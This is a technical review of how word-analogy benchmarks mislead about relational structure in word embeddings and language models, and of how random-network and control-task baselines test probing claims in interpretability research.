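| Cosine of b and b\* | GloVe: share of questions (%) | GloVe: accuracy (%) | word2vec: share of questions (%) | word2vec: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
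| 0–0.1 | 8.5 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.1–0.2 | 11.0 | 4.1 | 7.0 | 2.7 |
| 0.2–0.3 | 13.1 | 7.1 | 11.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.3–0.4 | 14.0 | 12.1 | 15.0 | 1.9 |
| 0.4–0.5 | 15.9 | 17.3 | 16.5 | 6.3 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 14.0 | 29.7 | 18.0 | 27.2 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 10.1 | 56.2 | 18.4 | 57.8 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 10.3 | 77.3 | 9.7 | 78.1 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 3.1 | 85.5 | 1.3 | 83.5 |

Questions with a cosine of 0.6 or more make up less than a quarter of the set but account for about 62% of GloVe's correct answers. Word2vec's accuracy stays below 7% until the cosine reaches 0.5, then rises quickly.

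The bands don't isolate similarity, because they contain different relations. Two forms of the same verb tend to have similar vectors, so the upper bands probably hold many inflections, which might also have the most regular offsets. Accuracy also rose with similarity for LRCos, which trains a classifier on examples of the target class instead of using the offset formula. It scored 1.8% in GloVe's lowest band and 88.5% in its highest. Distant answers may be harder to find by any method that favours words near b. High accuracy in the top bands is therefore compatible with regular offsets, but a baseline is needed to measure how much the offsets contributed.

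A smaller experiment by Rogers and colleagues held similarity fixed. They asked which word relates to "marry" as "reacquire" relates to "acquire", then repeated the question with nine other pairs of the same kind, such as tell : retell and adjust : readjust. The right answer was always "remarry", so its distance from "marry" never changed. Only apply : reapply produced that answer. The other pairs gave "fiancée", "betrothed", "eloped", "marries" or "marrying". The offset does influence the answer, since different pairs gave different words even though they express the same relation. But every wrong answer was closely connected with "marry".

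Rogers and colleagues conclude that an embedding scores well on the benchmark when the relation the test's makers chose for a word is also the one that links it to its close neighbours. No embedding can do this for every relation. The word nearest to "hot" can't be its comparative, its synonym and its antonym at once, and there is no reason why a general-purpose embedding should place one of them closer than the others.

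Similarity has complicated psychologists' work on analogies too. In 2020 Peterson, Chen and Griffiths found that simple similarity rules, such as choosing a word close to b, predicted the full range of people's answers better than the parallelogram did. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, gave the same 846 problems to six language models and asked people to rate the answers. Five models' answers got higher average ratings than the human answers, by at most 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. Closer fit to the parallelogram in GloVe vectors and the models' use of less common words helped explain the advantage, but closer similarity to the input words did not. Liu and colleagues conclude that the parallelogram describes what people consider a good analogy better than it describes how they produce one. They could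 reach that conclusion only because they measured similarity and parallelogram fit separately, which the analogy test doesn't do.

### Which relations were in the test

Geography dominates the overall score on the Google set, and the two lists of capitals alone supply 56.7% of the semantic questions. This imbalance can change which embedding scores higher. Levy and Goldberg compared skip-gram vectors with explicit vectors, which are built directly from word counts. With a version of the formula that multiplies cosines, the explicit vectors scored 68.2% and skip-gram 66.7%. Giving the 14 relations equal weight puts skip-gram ahead, 63.0% to 60.6%. Capitals account for much of the difference, since the explicit vectors scored 92.7% on the long list of world capitals and skip-gram scored 77.6%.

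BATS, introduced in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016), was an attempt to remove this imbalance. It gives every relation equal weight, with 2,450 questions each and 98,000 in all. It also accepts several answers where several are right, so "mammal" and "canine" are both correct for the kind of animal a dog is. Its grammatical questions avoid words like "walks", which can be a noun or a verb.

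The same GloVe vectors that averaged 80.4% on the Google set averaged 28.5% on BATS. Scores varied widely between relations. One embedding that Gladkova and colleagues built from word counts scored 77% on capitals, 71% on regular plurals and 0% on animals and their shelters. Only three of the ten derivational relations reached 20%, which was surprising because derivations look as regular as inflections. Some errors again came from words too close to the input. For the analogy cherry : red :: potato : ?, the count-based embeddings typically returned "potatoes" instead of a colour.

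A low score on a hard relation doesn't prove that the embedding lacks the information, because the question may be poor. Rogers and colleagues give the example trout : river :: lion : ?, to which a person might reasonably answer "den", "savanna" or "zoo". In *Insights into Analogy Completion from the Biomedical Domain*, Newman-Griffis, Lai and Fosler-Lussier (2017) point out that the words in a pair are usually related in more than one way. In brother : sister :: husband : wife, both pairs go from male to female, but one pair are siblings and the other are married. The offsets would match only if the gender difference outweighed everything else.

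Newman-Griffis and colleagues built a medical analogy test from 25 relations that they judged specific enough to make sensible questions, and they allowed several right answers. Accuracy was still below 10% on most relations. Many medical terms contain several words, and averaging those words' vectors may have blurred them, but a smaller test restricted to single words was not consistently easier. The success of 2013 didn't carry over to medicine, where nobody had chosen the relations to show off the method.

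Finley, Farmer and Pakhomov (2017), in *What Analogies Reveal about Word Vectors and their Compositionality*, examined why some relations work. They pooled four test sets into 152,251 questions covering 147 lists of word pairs. They scored each question by the reciprocal of the right answer's rank, so first place scores 1, second place 0.5 and tenth place 0.1, rather than marking answers right or wrong. They compared this score with a baseline that used the answer's rank among the neighbours of a\* or of b, whichever was better. This baseline can't be used to solve analogies, because choosing the better rank requires knowing the answer. But that choice favours similarity, so a gain over the baseline is good evidence that the formula adds something.

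| Type of relation | Lists | Average gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Named entities, such as countries and capitals | 10 | 0.420 |
| Inflections | 30 | 0.345 |
| Derivations | 12 | 0.106 |
| Other relations of meaning | 95 | 0.000 |

Gains varied widely between the lists behind these averages. Google's plurals went from 0.711 to 0.841, a small gain because the baseline was already high. Among the 95 lists in the last row, only those based on gender showed a clear gain. The Google gender list rose from 0.618 to 0.933. The famous "king" and "queen" example was therefore a poor guide to the rest of that group, because it came from the only kind of relation there for which the method works.

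Finley and colleagues suggest that the formula works when the contexts of the two words in a pair differ by only a small set of words. "Hot" and "hotter" occur with mostly the same words, except for a few grammatical ones, such as "than". A word's gender affects which pronouns appear near it. A name like "Amsterdam" refers to one place, so its contexts vary less than those of "dog", which refers to many animals. The same idea could explain why, among derivations, the formula did better on endings that mainly change a word's grammatical role, such as -ly and -ness, than on prefixes and suffixes that mainly change its meaning, such as re- and -less.

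This account fits the pattern, but Finley and colleagues proposed it after seeing the results and didn't count the context words that separate each pair. The gain also depends on which words are tested. It was 0.240 on the BATS list for gender and 0.316 on the Google list, although both test the same relation.

Capitals gained the most, from 0.200 to 0.950 on Google's shorter list, so closeness to a single input word can't explain why they were easy. Closeness to two input words might partly explain it. The baseline in this study takes the neighbours of a\* and b separately, while Linzen's method of ignoring a finds a word near both. That method accounted for much more of the accuracy on common capitals in the embedding with the ten-word window than in the one with the two-word window. Some of the gain on capitals may therefore come from finding a country associated with Baghdad, which doesn't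 require a consistent step from capitals to countries.

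## Do word vectors encode relations after all?

Word vectors do encode relations, but more weakly and for fewer relations than the analogy scores suggested. The faults in the test don't settle the question, because a conclusion drawn from a bad test can still be true. Fournier and colleagues complain that critics of word analogies often didn't make clear whether they were criticizing the test or the claim that embeddings store relations as offsets. To check the claim separately, they compared the offsets directly with each other instead of searching for a nearest word.

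### Concentration and consistency

Their first measure, the offset concentration score, is the average cosine between the offsets of one relation. It starts from N word pairs, such as 50 singular nouns with their plurals. Each pair gives an offset, which is then scaled to length one so that only its direction counts. If oᵢ is the scaled offset of pair i, then

concentration = (1 / (N(N − 1))) × the sum of oᵢ · oⱼ over all i ≠ j

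The score is 1 if all the offsets point the same way and close to 0 if their directions are unrelated.

A high concentration can arise without any link between the words in each pair. Suppose an embedding keeps all country names in one region and all capitals in another. Any step from a country to a capital then points roughly the same way, even a step from France to Beijing. Three countries and their capitals, with invented vectors, show the effect:

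| Country | Capital | Offset to its own capital | Offset to a wrong capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| France (1, 1) | Paris (11, 1) | (10, 0) | to Beijing: (10, 2) |
| China (1, 3) | Beijing (11, 3) | (10, 0) | to Tokyo: (10, 4) |
| Japan (1, 7) | Tokyo (11, 7) | (10, 0) | to Paris: (10, −6) |

The true offsets have a concentration of 1. The wrong ones still reach 0.78, although none of them links a country to its capital.

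The second measure, the pairing consistency score, corrects for this in four steps:

1. Compute the cosine between every two true offsets in the relation.
2. Keep the first words in place, shuffle the second words so that nobody's true partner remains, and compute the same cosines for the wrong pairs.
3. Find the probability that a cosine drawn at random from the true set is higher than one drawn from the shuffled set. (Statisticians call this the area under the curve.)
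4. Repeat with 50 different shuffles and average the results.

A score of 1 means that every true cosine is higher than every shuffled one, and 0.5 is chance. In the invented example the score is 1, because the true cosines are all 1 and the shuffled ones are all lower. The shuffled pairs work as a null model because they keep the two classes of words and remove only the correct pairing.

Fournier and colleagues applied both measures to BATS with the Google News vectors. They also built several kinds of artificial pairs that had no consistent pairing:

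| Word pairs | Inflections | Derivations | Encyclopedic | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real pairs: consistency | 0.851 | 0.679 | 0.559 | 0.539 |
| Real pairs: concentration | 0.295 | 0.156 | 0.198 | 0.031 |
| Shuffled within a relation: concentration | 0.111 | 0.088 | 0.170 | 0.015 |
| Mismatched classes of the same type: concentration | 0.147 | 0.120 | 0.260 | 0.093 |
| Mismatched classes of different types: concentration | 0.175 | 0.173 | 0.223 | 0.134 |
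| Random first words: concentration | 0.090 | 0.075 | 0.204 | 0.069 |
| Random second words: concentration | 0.063 | 0.060 | 0.137 | 0.059 |

Pairs of entirely random words had a concentration of zero, and all the artificial sets had a consistency within 0.001 of 0.5.

The encyclopedic column shows why parallel offsets prove little. Its mismatched pairs join the first words of one relation to the second words of another, for example countries to animal noises, yet their offsets are more parallel (0.260) than those of the real pairs (0.198). Using random first words also makes the offsets slightly more parallel than the real ones. Fournier and colleagues suggest that mismatched classes may lie further apart, which would narrow the angles between the offsets. Shuffling the real pairs lowers their parallelism only to 0.170, so most of it comes from where the classes lie.

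For inflections, however, shuffling cuts the concentration from 0.295 to 0.111, and a cosine between two true offsets is higher than a shuffled one 85% of the time. The embedding therefore holds something specific to pairs such as "student" and "students", even though the offsets are still far from parallel. The true cosine is higher 56% of the time for encyclopedic relations and 54% for lexicographic ones. Each of these figures is an average over ten relations, so it could mask a few strong relations among weak ones.

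The choice of summary also affects how impressive the offsets look. Some studies would compare each offset with the average direction of the set, rather than with the other offsets. Fournier and colleagues show that the mean cosine is then

√(1/N + ((N − 1)/N) × concentration)

With 50 pairs, a concentration of 0.295 corresponds to a score of about 0.56 when each offset is compared with the average offset. Offsets with no common direction would still score 0.14, because each one is included in that average.

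Pairing consistency ranks embeddings differently from the analogy test. Fournier and colleagues give these scores for the six embeddings whose analogy results appeared earlier:

| Embedding | Inflections | Derivations | Encyclopedic | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.851 | 0.679 | 0.559 | 0.539 |
| GloVe | 0.860 | 0.710 | 0.623 | 0.550 |
| dict2vec | 0.700 | 0.630 | 0.628 | 0.534 |
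| Numberbatch | 0.924 | 0.805 | 0.674 | 0.552 |
| BERT | 0.821 | 0.632 | 0.569 | 0.517 |
| GPT-2 | 0.651 | 0.732 | 0.513 | 0.508 |

Numberbatch has the highest score in every column, although it scored only about half as high as word2vec on inflections in the normal analogy test. Its makers had also found it strong in their own evaluations. Word2vec scored higher on encyclopedic relations than on derivations in the analogy test, but its consistency is higher for derivations. Fournier and colleagues think the layout of the word classes probably inflated the encyclopedic analogy scores.

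### Relations that the formula missed

A low analogy score doesn't show that an embedding lacks a relation. In *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016) tested the same vectors on the same questions with different search methods. The standard formula takes its offset from a single example, so any peculiarity of that example affects the answer. "Queen" is also the name of a band, for instance, so its vector may differ from the vector for "king" in more than gender. For lion : pride :: bird : ?, the formula returned "ambition" instead of "flock".

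One alternative was to average the offset over many pairs. Another was LRCos, the method that combines a classifier with similarity to b. Both methods learned from 48 of a relation's 50 pairs and then answered questions about the other two. With skip-gram vectors, the accuracy on BATS was:

| Type of relation | One offset (%) | Average offset (%) | LRCos (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflections | 61.0 | 69.8 | 87.2 |
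| Derivations | 11.2 | 15.2 | 45.6 |
| Encyclopedic | 26.5 | 34.6 | 43.6 |
| Lexicographic | 9.1 | 9.6 | 15.4 |

The choice of method could also change which embedding scored higher. On the Google set, an embedding built from word counts was 21.5 points behind GloVe with the standard formula (58.1% vs. 79.6%), but 0.9 points ahead with LRCos (74.6% vs. 73.7%). Drozd and colleagues conclude that a poor result with the formula shows only that the formula can't detect the relation.

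But LRCos can succeed even if no fixed offset encodes the relation, because it needs only a word of the right class near b. Averaging the offset is a fairer test of the original claim, because it still applies the same offset to every pair. On derivations, averaging gained only 4 points, while LRCos gained 34. Drozd and colleagues acknowledge a related objection, that a method based on machine learning might be too good at ignoring noise to serve as a benchmark.

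### Schluter's case against expecting analogies

Schluter argues that there was never a good reason to expect analogies in these embeddings. Training puts words with similar contexts close together, so "Dane", "Frenchman" and "Spaniard" form one group, and "Danish", "French" and "Spanish" another. Grouping doesn't require "Dane" to have the same position relative to "Danish" as "Frenchman" has to "French". Swapping the vectors for "Dane" and "Frenchman" would break the analogies but leave the average cosine within their group unchanged, because the sum would contain the same terms in a different order.

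This is a sound argument against inferring analogies from similarity scores. It is weaker as an argument about training, because skip-gram adjusts each word's vector to predict that word's own neighbours, not to optimise the average similarity of a group. After the swap, the vector for "Dane" would predict words that occur near "Frenchman", so its predictions would get worse. Training therefore favours particular positions within a group, though these positions need not form parallelograms. Pairing consistency, which Fournier and colleagues introduced two years later, measures the property that Schluter's swap would destroy. It was above chance for every type of relation they tested.

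Schluter also objects to the common practice of scaling all word vectors to length one before the test, which discards any information in their lengths. Keeping the original lengths cut GloVe's normal score on the Google set from 46.2% to 20.6% for vectors of 50 numbers, and from 71.9% to 65.3% for vectors of 300. Schluter takes the drop as a sign that much of the success was misleading. On the unrestricted test, however, the 300-number vectors scored higher with their original lengths, at 25.9% compared with 19.4%.

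Schluter's strongest criticism is of the two-dimensional plots that made the analogies so persuasive, like the 2013 plot of countries and capitals. These plots are usually made with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the points vary most and flattens them onto the first two. Given only countries and capitals, it tends to choose a direction running from one group to the other. Lines joining the pairs then cross the plot in much the same direction, as long as each group is reasonably compact. In the invented example, lines from countries to the wrong capitals would also look fairly parallel. If the method were applied to the whole vocabulary, even offsets that are parallel in the full space might hardly show, because the line joining a pair can be almost perpendicular to the plane of the plot. These plots are therefore poor evidence of whether the offsets are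 parallel.

### Why offsets might line up

Nobody trained word2vec to produce analogies, so the regularity that remains needs an explanation. Most theories begin with pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(w, c) = log [p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c))]

Here p(w, c) is the probability of finding w and c in the same stretch of text. In the common version of skip-gram, the dot product of a word's vector and a context word's vector approximates their PMI. One can therefore ask when the PMI values themselves would give matching offsets. From the definition,

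PMI(king, c) − PMI(queen, c) = log [p(c | king) / p(c | queen)]

where p(c | king) is the probability of finding c near "king". If the ratio on the right is the same for "man" and "woman", whatever word c is, the two offsets are equal. The word "she", for example, would have to be more common near "queen" than near "king" by the same factor as it is near "woman" than near "man".

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) based a theory on this kind of condition. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, object that the theory leaves open how closely real text meets the condition and how many numbers per word an embedding needs. Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, argue that the theory requires the four words of an analogy to lie in one plane, which is unlikely because real offsets are far from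 parallel.

Allen and Hospedales proposed a different explanation the same year. Allen (2022), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation*, illustrates the underlying idea with sums such as "man" + "royal" = "king". Two sets of words paraphrase each other if the words around them have the same distribution. On this account, the analogy works because "king" and "woman" together paraphrase "man" and "queen" together. In terms of PMI,

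PMI(b\*) = PMI(b) + PMI(a\*) − PMI(a) + paraphrase error + dependence errors

where PMI(b\*) is the list of PMI values between b\* and every word in the vocabulary. The paraphrase error measures how far the neighbours of one set differ from those of the other. The dependence errors arise because the words within a set don't occur independently. If paraphrasing explains successful analogies, the first error should be small for them.

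Fournier and Dunbar tested the paraphrase explanation on 100 million characters of Wikipedia. Only 16% of the word sets needed for the BATS analogies occurred together within a window of five words, yet vectors trained with that window performed about as well as expected on the test. For the sets that did occur, they ranked the supposed paraphrase against all 100 million pairs of the 10,000 most common words. A good paraphrase should rank near the top, but the average rank ranged from about 727,000th to 52 millionth, depending on the relation. Allen and Hospedales had restricted their theory to windows large enough for the relevant words to occur together, and a small corpus gives rough estimates for rare combinations. Even so, ranks this low count heavily against the explanation for embeddings like these.

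Korchinski and colleagues model every word as a list of yes-or-no attributes, coded +1 and −1, and assume that each attribute affects the word's context independently of the others. With two attributes, royal and female, "king" is (+1, −1), "man" is (−1, −1) and "woman" is (−1, +1). Then king − man + woman is (+1, +1), which is "queen". Because the attributes act independently, their effects on co-occurrence multiply. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the PMI vectors follow the same arithmetic as the attributes. In the model, the analogies are exact when the embedding has at least as many dimensions as there are attributes.

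The model also explains the surprising earlier finding that analogies survive when researchers delete from the training text every direct pairing of the words involved, such as sentences containing both "king" and "queen". In the model, the female attribute affects how a word co-occurs with the entire vocabulary, so deleting a few entries has little effect. When Korchinski and colleagues removed such pairings from a table of Wikipedia co-occurrences, accuracy fell only slightly. Their formula for accuracy uses a search over the whole vocabulary and does not exclude the input words.

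Real words are more complicated than this model assumes. Korchinski and colleagues note that "bank" has several meanings and that some attributes form hierarchies. Their model tolerates noise in the counts, but its basic version predicts exactly parallel offsets. In the Google News vectors, even the inflectional offsets are typically more than 70 degrees apart. The model is therefore better evidence for why a common direction exists than for how strong that direction should be.

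Other recent theories also try to explain the geometry by the statistics of text and the course of training. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) derives the arrangement of representations from symmetries in how often words occur together, and reports the predicted structure in both word embeddings and language models. It too finds that the structure survives large disturbances to the co-occurrence counts, because many words collectively support it. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) analyses how close to parallel the offsets for the same concept become during training, measured by the cosine between them.

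### What people consider a good analogy

Psychologists disagree about whether parallelograms describe human thinking. Liu and colleagues concluded, in reply to Peterson, Chen and Griffiths, that the parallelogram describes good analogies better than it describes how people produce them.

Liu and colleagues measured how well each answer fitted the parallelogram by taking the cosine between a\* − a and b\* − b in GloVe vectors. When the models' answers fitted better than the human answers to the same question, they also tended to get better ratings, with a standardised coefficient of about 0.2. Greater similarity to b was associated with slightly worse ratings. The models' overall advantage disappeared when the researchers compared only the most common answer from each side, because much of it had come from weak, uncommon human answers. But parallelogram fit still predicted which of the two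 common answers people preferred.

They also caution against using average rank to compare the parallelogram with simple similarity rules, which do better on that measure. A rule's average rank depends heavily on its worst misses, and 1% of human answers accounted for half of the parallelogram's average. The parallelogram placed more of people's answers near the top of its list than similarity did. After Liu and colleagues adjusted the GloVe vectors to form better parallelograms, using word pairs that did not appear in the test, the parallelogram's top-ranked word matched 9.8% of human answers, up from 4.8%.

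All these results concern where the answers fall in GloVe space. Liu and colleagues also looked at activations inside four of the language models, where parallelogram fit predicted ratings much more weakly, with coefficients between 0.033 and 0.094, compared with 0.193 in GloVe. So the models' answers may form good parallelograms in a word embedding even if the models don't compute them that way. It is also unclear how much of the fit in GloVe reflects the relation. An answer from the wrong class of words would probably get both a poor cosine and a poor rating, and the shuffled pairs of Fournier and colleagues show how much classes alone can contribute to a cosine between offsets.

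### Vector arithmetic inside language models

Recent studies of language models have often kept the input words as possible answers but made the search easier in other ways. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) tested arithmetic such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing on activations from Llama-2-7b. The arithmetic was 47% accurate when applied directly to the activations. Attention heads carry information from one word to another in a language model, and some copy a word's meaning while others copy its exact form. Accuracy rose to 80% when the researchers passed the activations through a matrix built from the weights of 80 meaning-copying heads.

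Feucht and colleagues allowed the input words as answers, and they note that in some grammatical tasks the wrong answers were often input words. However, they searched only words from the same task, so a list of 68 cities with their states provides at most 136 candidates, far fewer than a full vocabulary. They compare their results with random guessing and with a matrix built from all the model's heads, but not with the nearest neighbour of b. Similarity could therefore account for part of the 80%.

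Feucht and colleagues also explain why the arithmetic must fail for opposites. Because "possible" and "impossible" are opposites of each other, possible − impossible would have to equal impossible − possible, which can happen only if the two vectors are identical. Some lexicographic relations may have such low concentration for this reason, rather than because the embedding failed to learn them.

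The lower accuracy on unprocessed activations makes sense if vectors hold much more than meaning. *ICA Lens* (2026) splits the fixed word vectors of another model, Qwen 3.5 2B, into statistically independent components. "King" and "queen" share a component for royalty. "Queen" also has strong components for female words and for the letter Q, while "king" has one for the letter K. The difference between the two vectors therefore mixes gender with spelling, and there is no reason to expect the same spelling difference between "man" and "woman".

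Offsets line up far better when an experimenter changes just one thing. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) took sentences such as "the actor will see the chef" and swapped only the subject or only the object. In one model, ModernBERT, the offsets for the same change of subject had an average cosine of 0.89. Zhang and McCoy also trained small networks to copy or reverse sequences of numbers, and analogy arithmetic gave the right sequence 99.2% of the time. The candidates were all the sequences used in the evaluation, and they deliberately did not exclude the input sequences.

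Their explanation is that the vector for a sentence is a sum of terms, each combining a word with its role. Replacing the actor with a linguist changes only the subject term:

offset = W(f(linguist) − f(actor)) ⊗ r(subject)

Here f is the vector for a word, r is the vector for a role, ⊗ combines the two and W is a fixed linear map. Everything else in the sentence cancels, so the offset is the same whatever the linguist sees. That fits the results well, but an embedding that just added up the vectors of a sentence's words would also give identical offsets, even though it doesn't represent who saw whom. Getting a cosine of 0.89 for one substitution in a fixed sentence is also much easier than matching "man" and "woman" with "king" and "queen", which differ in many ways at once.

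In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) looked for a relation that doesn't need parallel offsets. They used activations from Gemma-2-2B to compare words for states of water, such as "icy water" and "boiling water", with temperatures in Celsius. The offset from icy to boiling water was nearly at right angles to the one from 1 °C to 100 °C. The average cosine for matching offsets was only 0.07, so a test of parallel offsets would have found almost no relation between the two sets.

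Cowley and colleagues then asked whether the offsets had the same arrangement within each set. If so, when the step from icy to boiling water is more like one water step than another, the same would be true of the corresponding temperature steps. They computed the cosine distances between all 49 water offsets, did the same for the temperature offsets, and correlated the ranks of the two lists. The correlation was 0.62. Shuffled labels gave an average of 0.31, because two offsets that share a word resemble each other however they are labelled, and almost none of the 5,000 shuffles matched the real result. Without the shuffles, a reader might have compared 0.62 with zero and thought the agreement was twice as strong as it was. The exclusion rule doesn't apply here because the method doesn't search for a nearest word.

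Even within language models, the answer depends on the relation. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue that a claim of linear structure means little unless it specifies the model, layer, feature and data. In one study they review, Llama 2 had linear directions for gender, plurals and capitals, but not for parts and wholes. In another, Merullo and colleagues found that GPT-J and OLMo 7B represent a relation linearly when its words often occur together in text, as countries and capitals do. For rarer pairings, such as companies and their chief executives, they found no linear representation.

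## Does a probe find more in a trained network than in a random one?

A probe usually finds more in a trained network than in one with the same architecture but random weights. However, the margin is often much smaller than the margin over chance, and in some experiments it disappears. The random network is a harder baseline for a probe to beat than random guessing or always giving the most common label. Scores on the analogy test similarly looked far better against blind guessing than against Linzen's nearest-neighbour baseline.

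### Probes that succeed on random networks

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, trained probes on LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text word by word. The probes predicted each word's part of speech, or one of 1,327 finer categories describing its grammatical role. Probes on LSTMs with random weights came within 3 percentage points of those on the best trained model for parts of speech and within 8 for the finer categories.

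A random network has learned no grammar, but it preserves information about its input. Each word enters as its own vector, and the random weights mix it with its neighbours in a fixed way. Given enough labelled examples, a probe can memorise which mixtures go with which tags. Zhang and Bowman's results support this explanation. Their probes for identifying a neighbouring word did better on the random networks than on any trained one. When they trained the tagging probes on only 1% of the training sentences, the probes did worse on the random networks than on any trained one, and worse than a rule that gives each word its most frequent tag.

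Sentiment is also easy to read from random networks. *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift* (2023) cites an earlier result in which probes on random LSTMs reached 80.7% accuracy on a standard set of positive and negative film-review sentences.

### Control tasks and description length

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, randomised the labels instead of the network. Their control task draws a part-of-speech tag at random for each distinct word and keeps it for every occurrence, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. These labels follow no grammar, and a probe can learn them only by memorising words. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. For the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, they found:

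| Probe | Real tags (%) | Control tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are nearly equal in accuracy on the real tags. But the large one can also learn nearly any tag for any word, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about how ELMo represents grammar. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. With the linear probe, ELMo's first layer has higher accuracy than its second (97.2% to 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 to 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer benefit from easier access to the word's identity.

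Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised the answers, but doesn't prove that it did. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions the assumption that success on a control task must be due to the probe alone. Its own method, which probes a model through prompts, scored 74.48% on random tags, only about 20 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective method tested, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

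Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs as well as how accurate it becomes. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the network's vectors, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them in as few bits as possible. In one version, Alice sends a first block of labels without any help from a probe. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block, and so on:

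bits = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block of labels | their vectors)

Here t₁ is the size of the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and the sum runs over the later blocks. If the vectors make the task easy, the probe learns it early and the total is small. On ELMo's word vectors, which don't yet include context, a probe scored 93.7% on real tags and 96.3% on control tags, so its selectivity was negative. But sending the real tags took 173 kilobits, compared with 302 for the control tags.

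Voita and Titov then kept ELMo's trained word vectors and replaced all the weights above them with random matrices. They compared probes for parts of speech and for types of phrase, such as noun phrases:

| What the probe reads | Parts of speech: accuracy (%) | Kilobits | Phrase types: accuracy (%) | Kilobits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained word vectors alone | 91.3 | 462 | 75.9 | 1,149 |
| Random first layer | 95.7 | 294 | 77.6 | 1,081 |
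| Trained first layer | 97.8 | 192 | 86.4 | 570 |

A probe identifies parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its word vectors, but random layers provide about two-thirds of that gain. For phrase types, they provide only about a sixth. Mixing in the neighbouring words in any fixed way is nearly enough to tell whether a word is a noun or a verb, so parts of speech are a poor test of what a network has learned from training.

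### The dead salmon test

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis showed apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem when a full analysis of a network known to lack the relevant mechanism still produces an explanation. Correcting for multiple comparisons would remove the simplest cases, but it can't rule out an effect that is large compared with chance and no larger than in a random network.

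The paper's remedy is a significance test with random networks as the null model:

1. Train the probe on the real network and record its score.
2. Randomise the network's weights B times, and repeat the whole analysis on each random network.
3. Compute p = (1 + number of random networks scoring at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1).

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.01. If three of them match or beat the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04, and if seven do, it is about 0.08. Getting below the usual threshold of 0.05 takes at least 20 random networks. A study that tests many layers separately needs more, because each test is another chance for a false positive, as the salmon study showed. For twelve layers, the simplest correction divides the threshold by twelve, to about 0.004, which takes at least 239 random networks to reach.

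The paper reports three experiments, each with 100 random networks. In the first, linear probes classified film reviews as positive or negative from BERT's activations, averaged over each of 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than chance, but no layer's results were statistically distinguishable from those of the random networks. The gap tended to widen in later layers.

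The second experiment probed BERT for parts of speech on 500 sentences. Every layer scored well above a baseline that always gives the most common tag. Only the middle layers clearly beat the random networks, and by a much smaller margin.

The third used Pythia-160m, a small language model, and a list of places around the world. A probe predicted each place's latitude and longitude from the activations for its name, and was scored by R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that it explains. This time the random networks kept the trained word embeddings, and only the layers above them were random. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Passing them through random layers lowered it to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained model's final layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the random ones.

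That last figure measures the gap relative to the spread among random networks, so it can be very large even when the gap is small, if those networks all score nearly the same. The paper calls the improvement slight. Beating 0.38 is also easier than beating 0.45, the score available before any layer has run. Because the embeddings were trained, this null model already contains some of what Pythia learned about places, so the experiment measures only what the layers add.

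### What a failed test means

A layer that fails the test may still contain the information. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, show that it usually must. Processing data can't add information about a property, so if S is a sentence, R is the network's representation of it and T is the tag to predict, then

I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. If different sentences always get different vectors, nothing is lost either, and the two sides are equal. BERT then holds exactly as much information about grammar as the plain text does. The same argument applies to a random network that keeps its inputs distinct.

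Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the most accurate probe available, and that it is a false choice to ask whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe has merely learned the task. But then the question of whether a network contains a property has almost the same answer for every network. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, point out that an encrypted document contains the same information about its topic as the plain version, but a reader without the key can use only the plain version. It is more useful to ask how easily a given kind of probe can read the property.

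The sentiment result therefore shows only that training did not make sentiment measurably easier for a linear probe to read from averaged activations on 1,000 sentences. An average of random word vectors still carries some information about which words occurred, and a word like "dreadful" or "superb" is often enough to identify the sentiment. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the same warning about its second experiment, where much of the part-of-speech information is already available from the word embeddings and survives the random layers.

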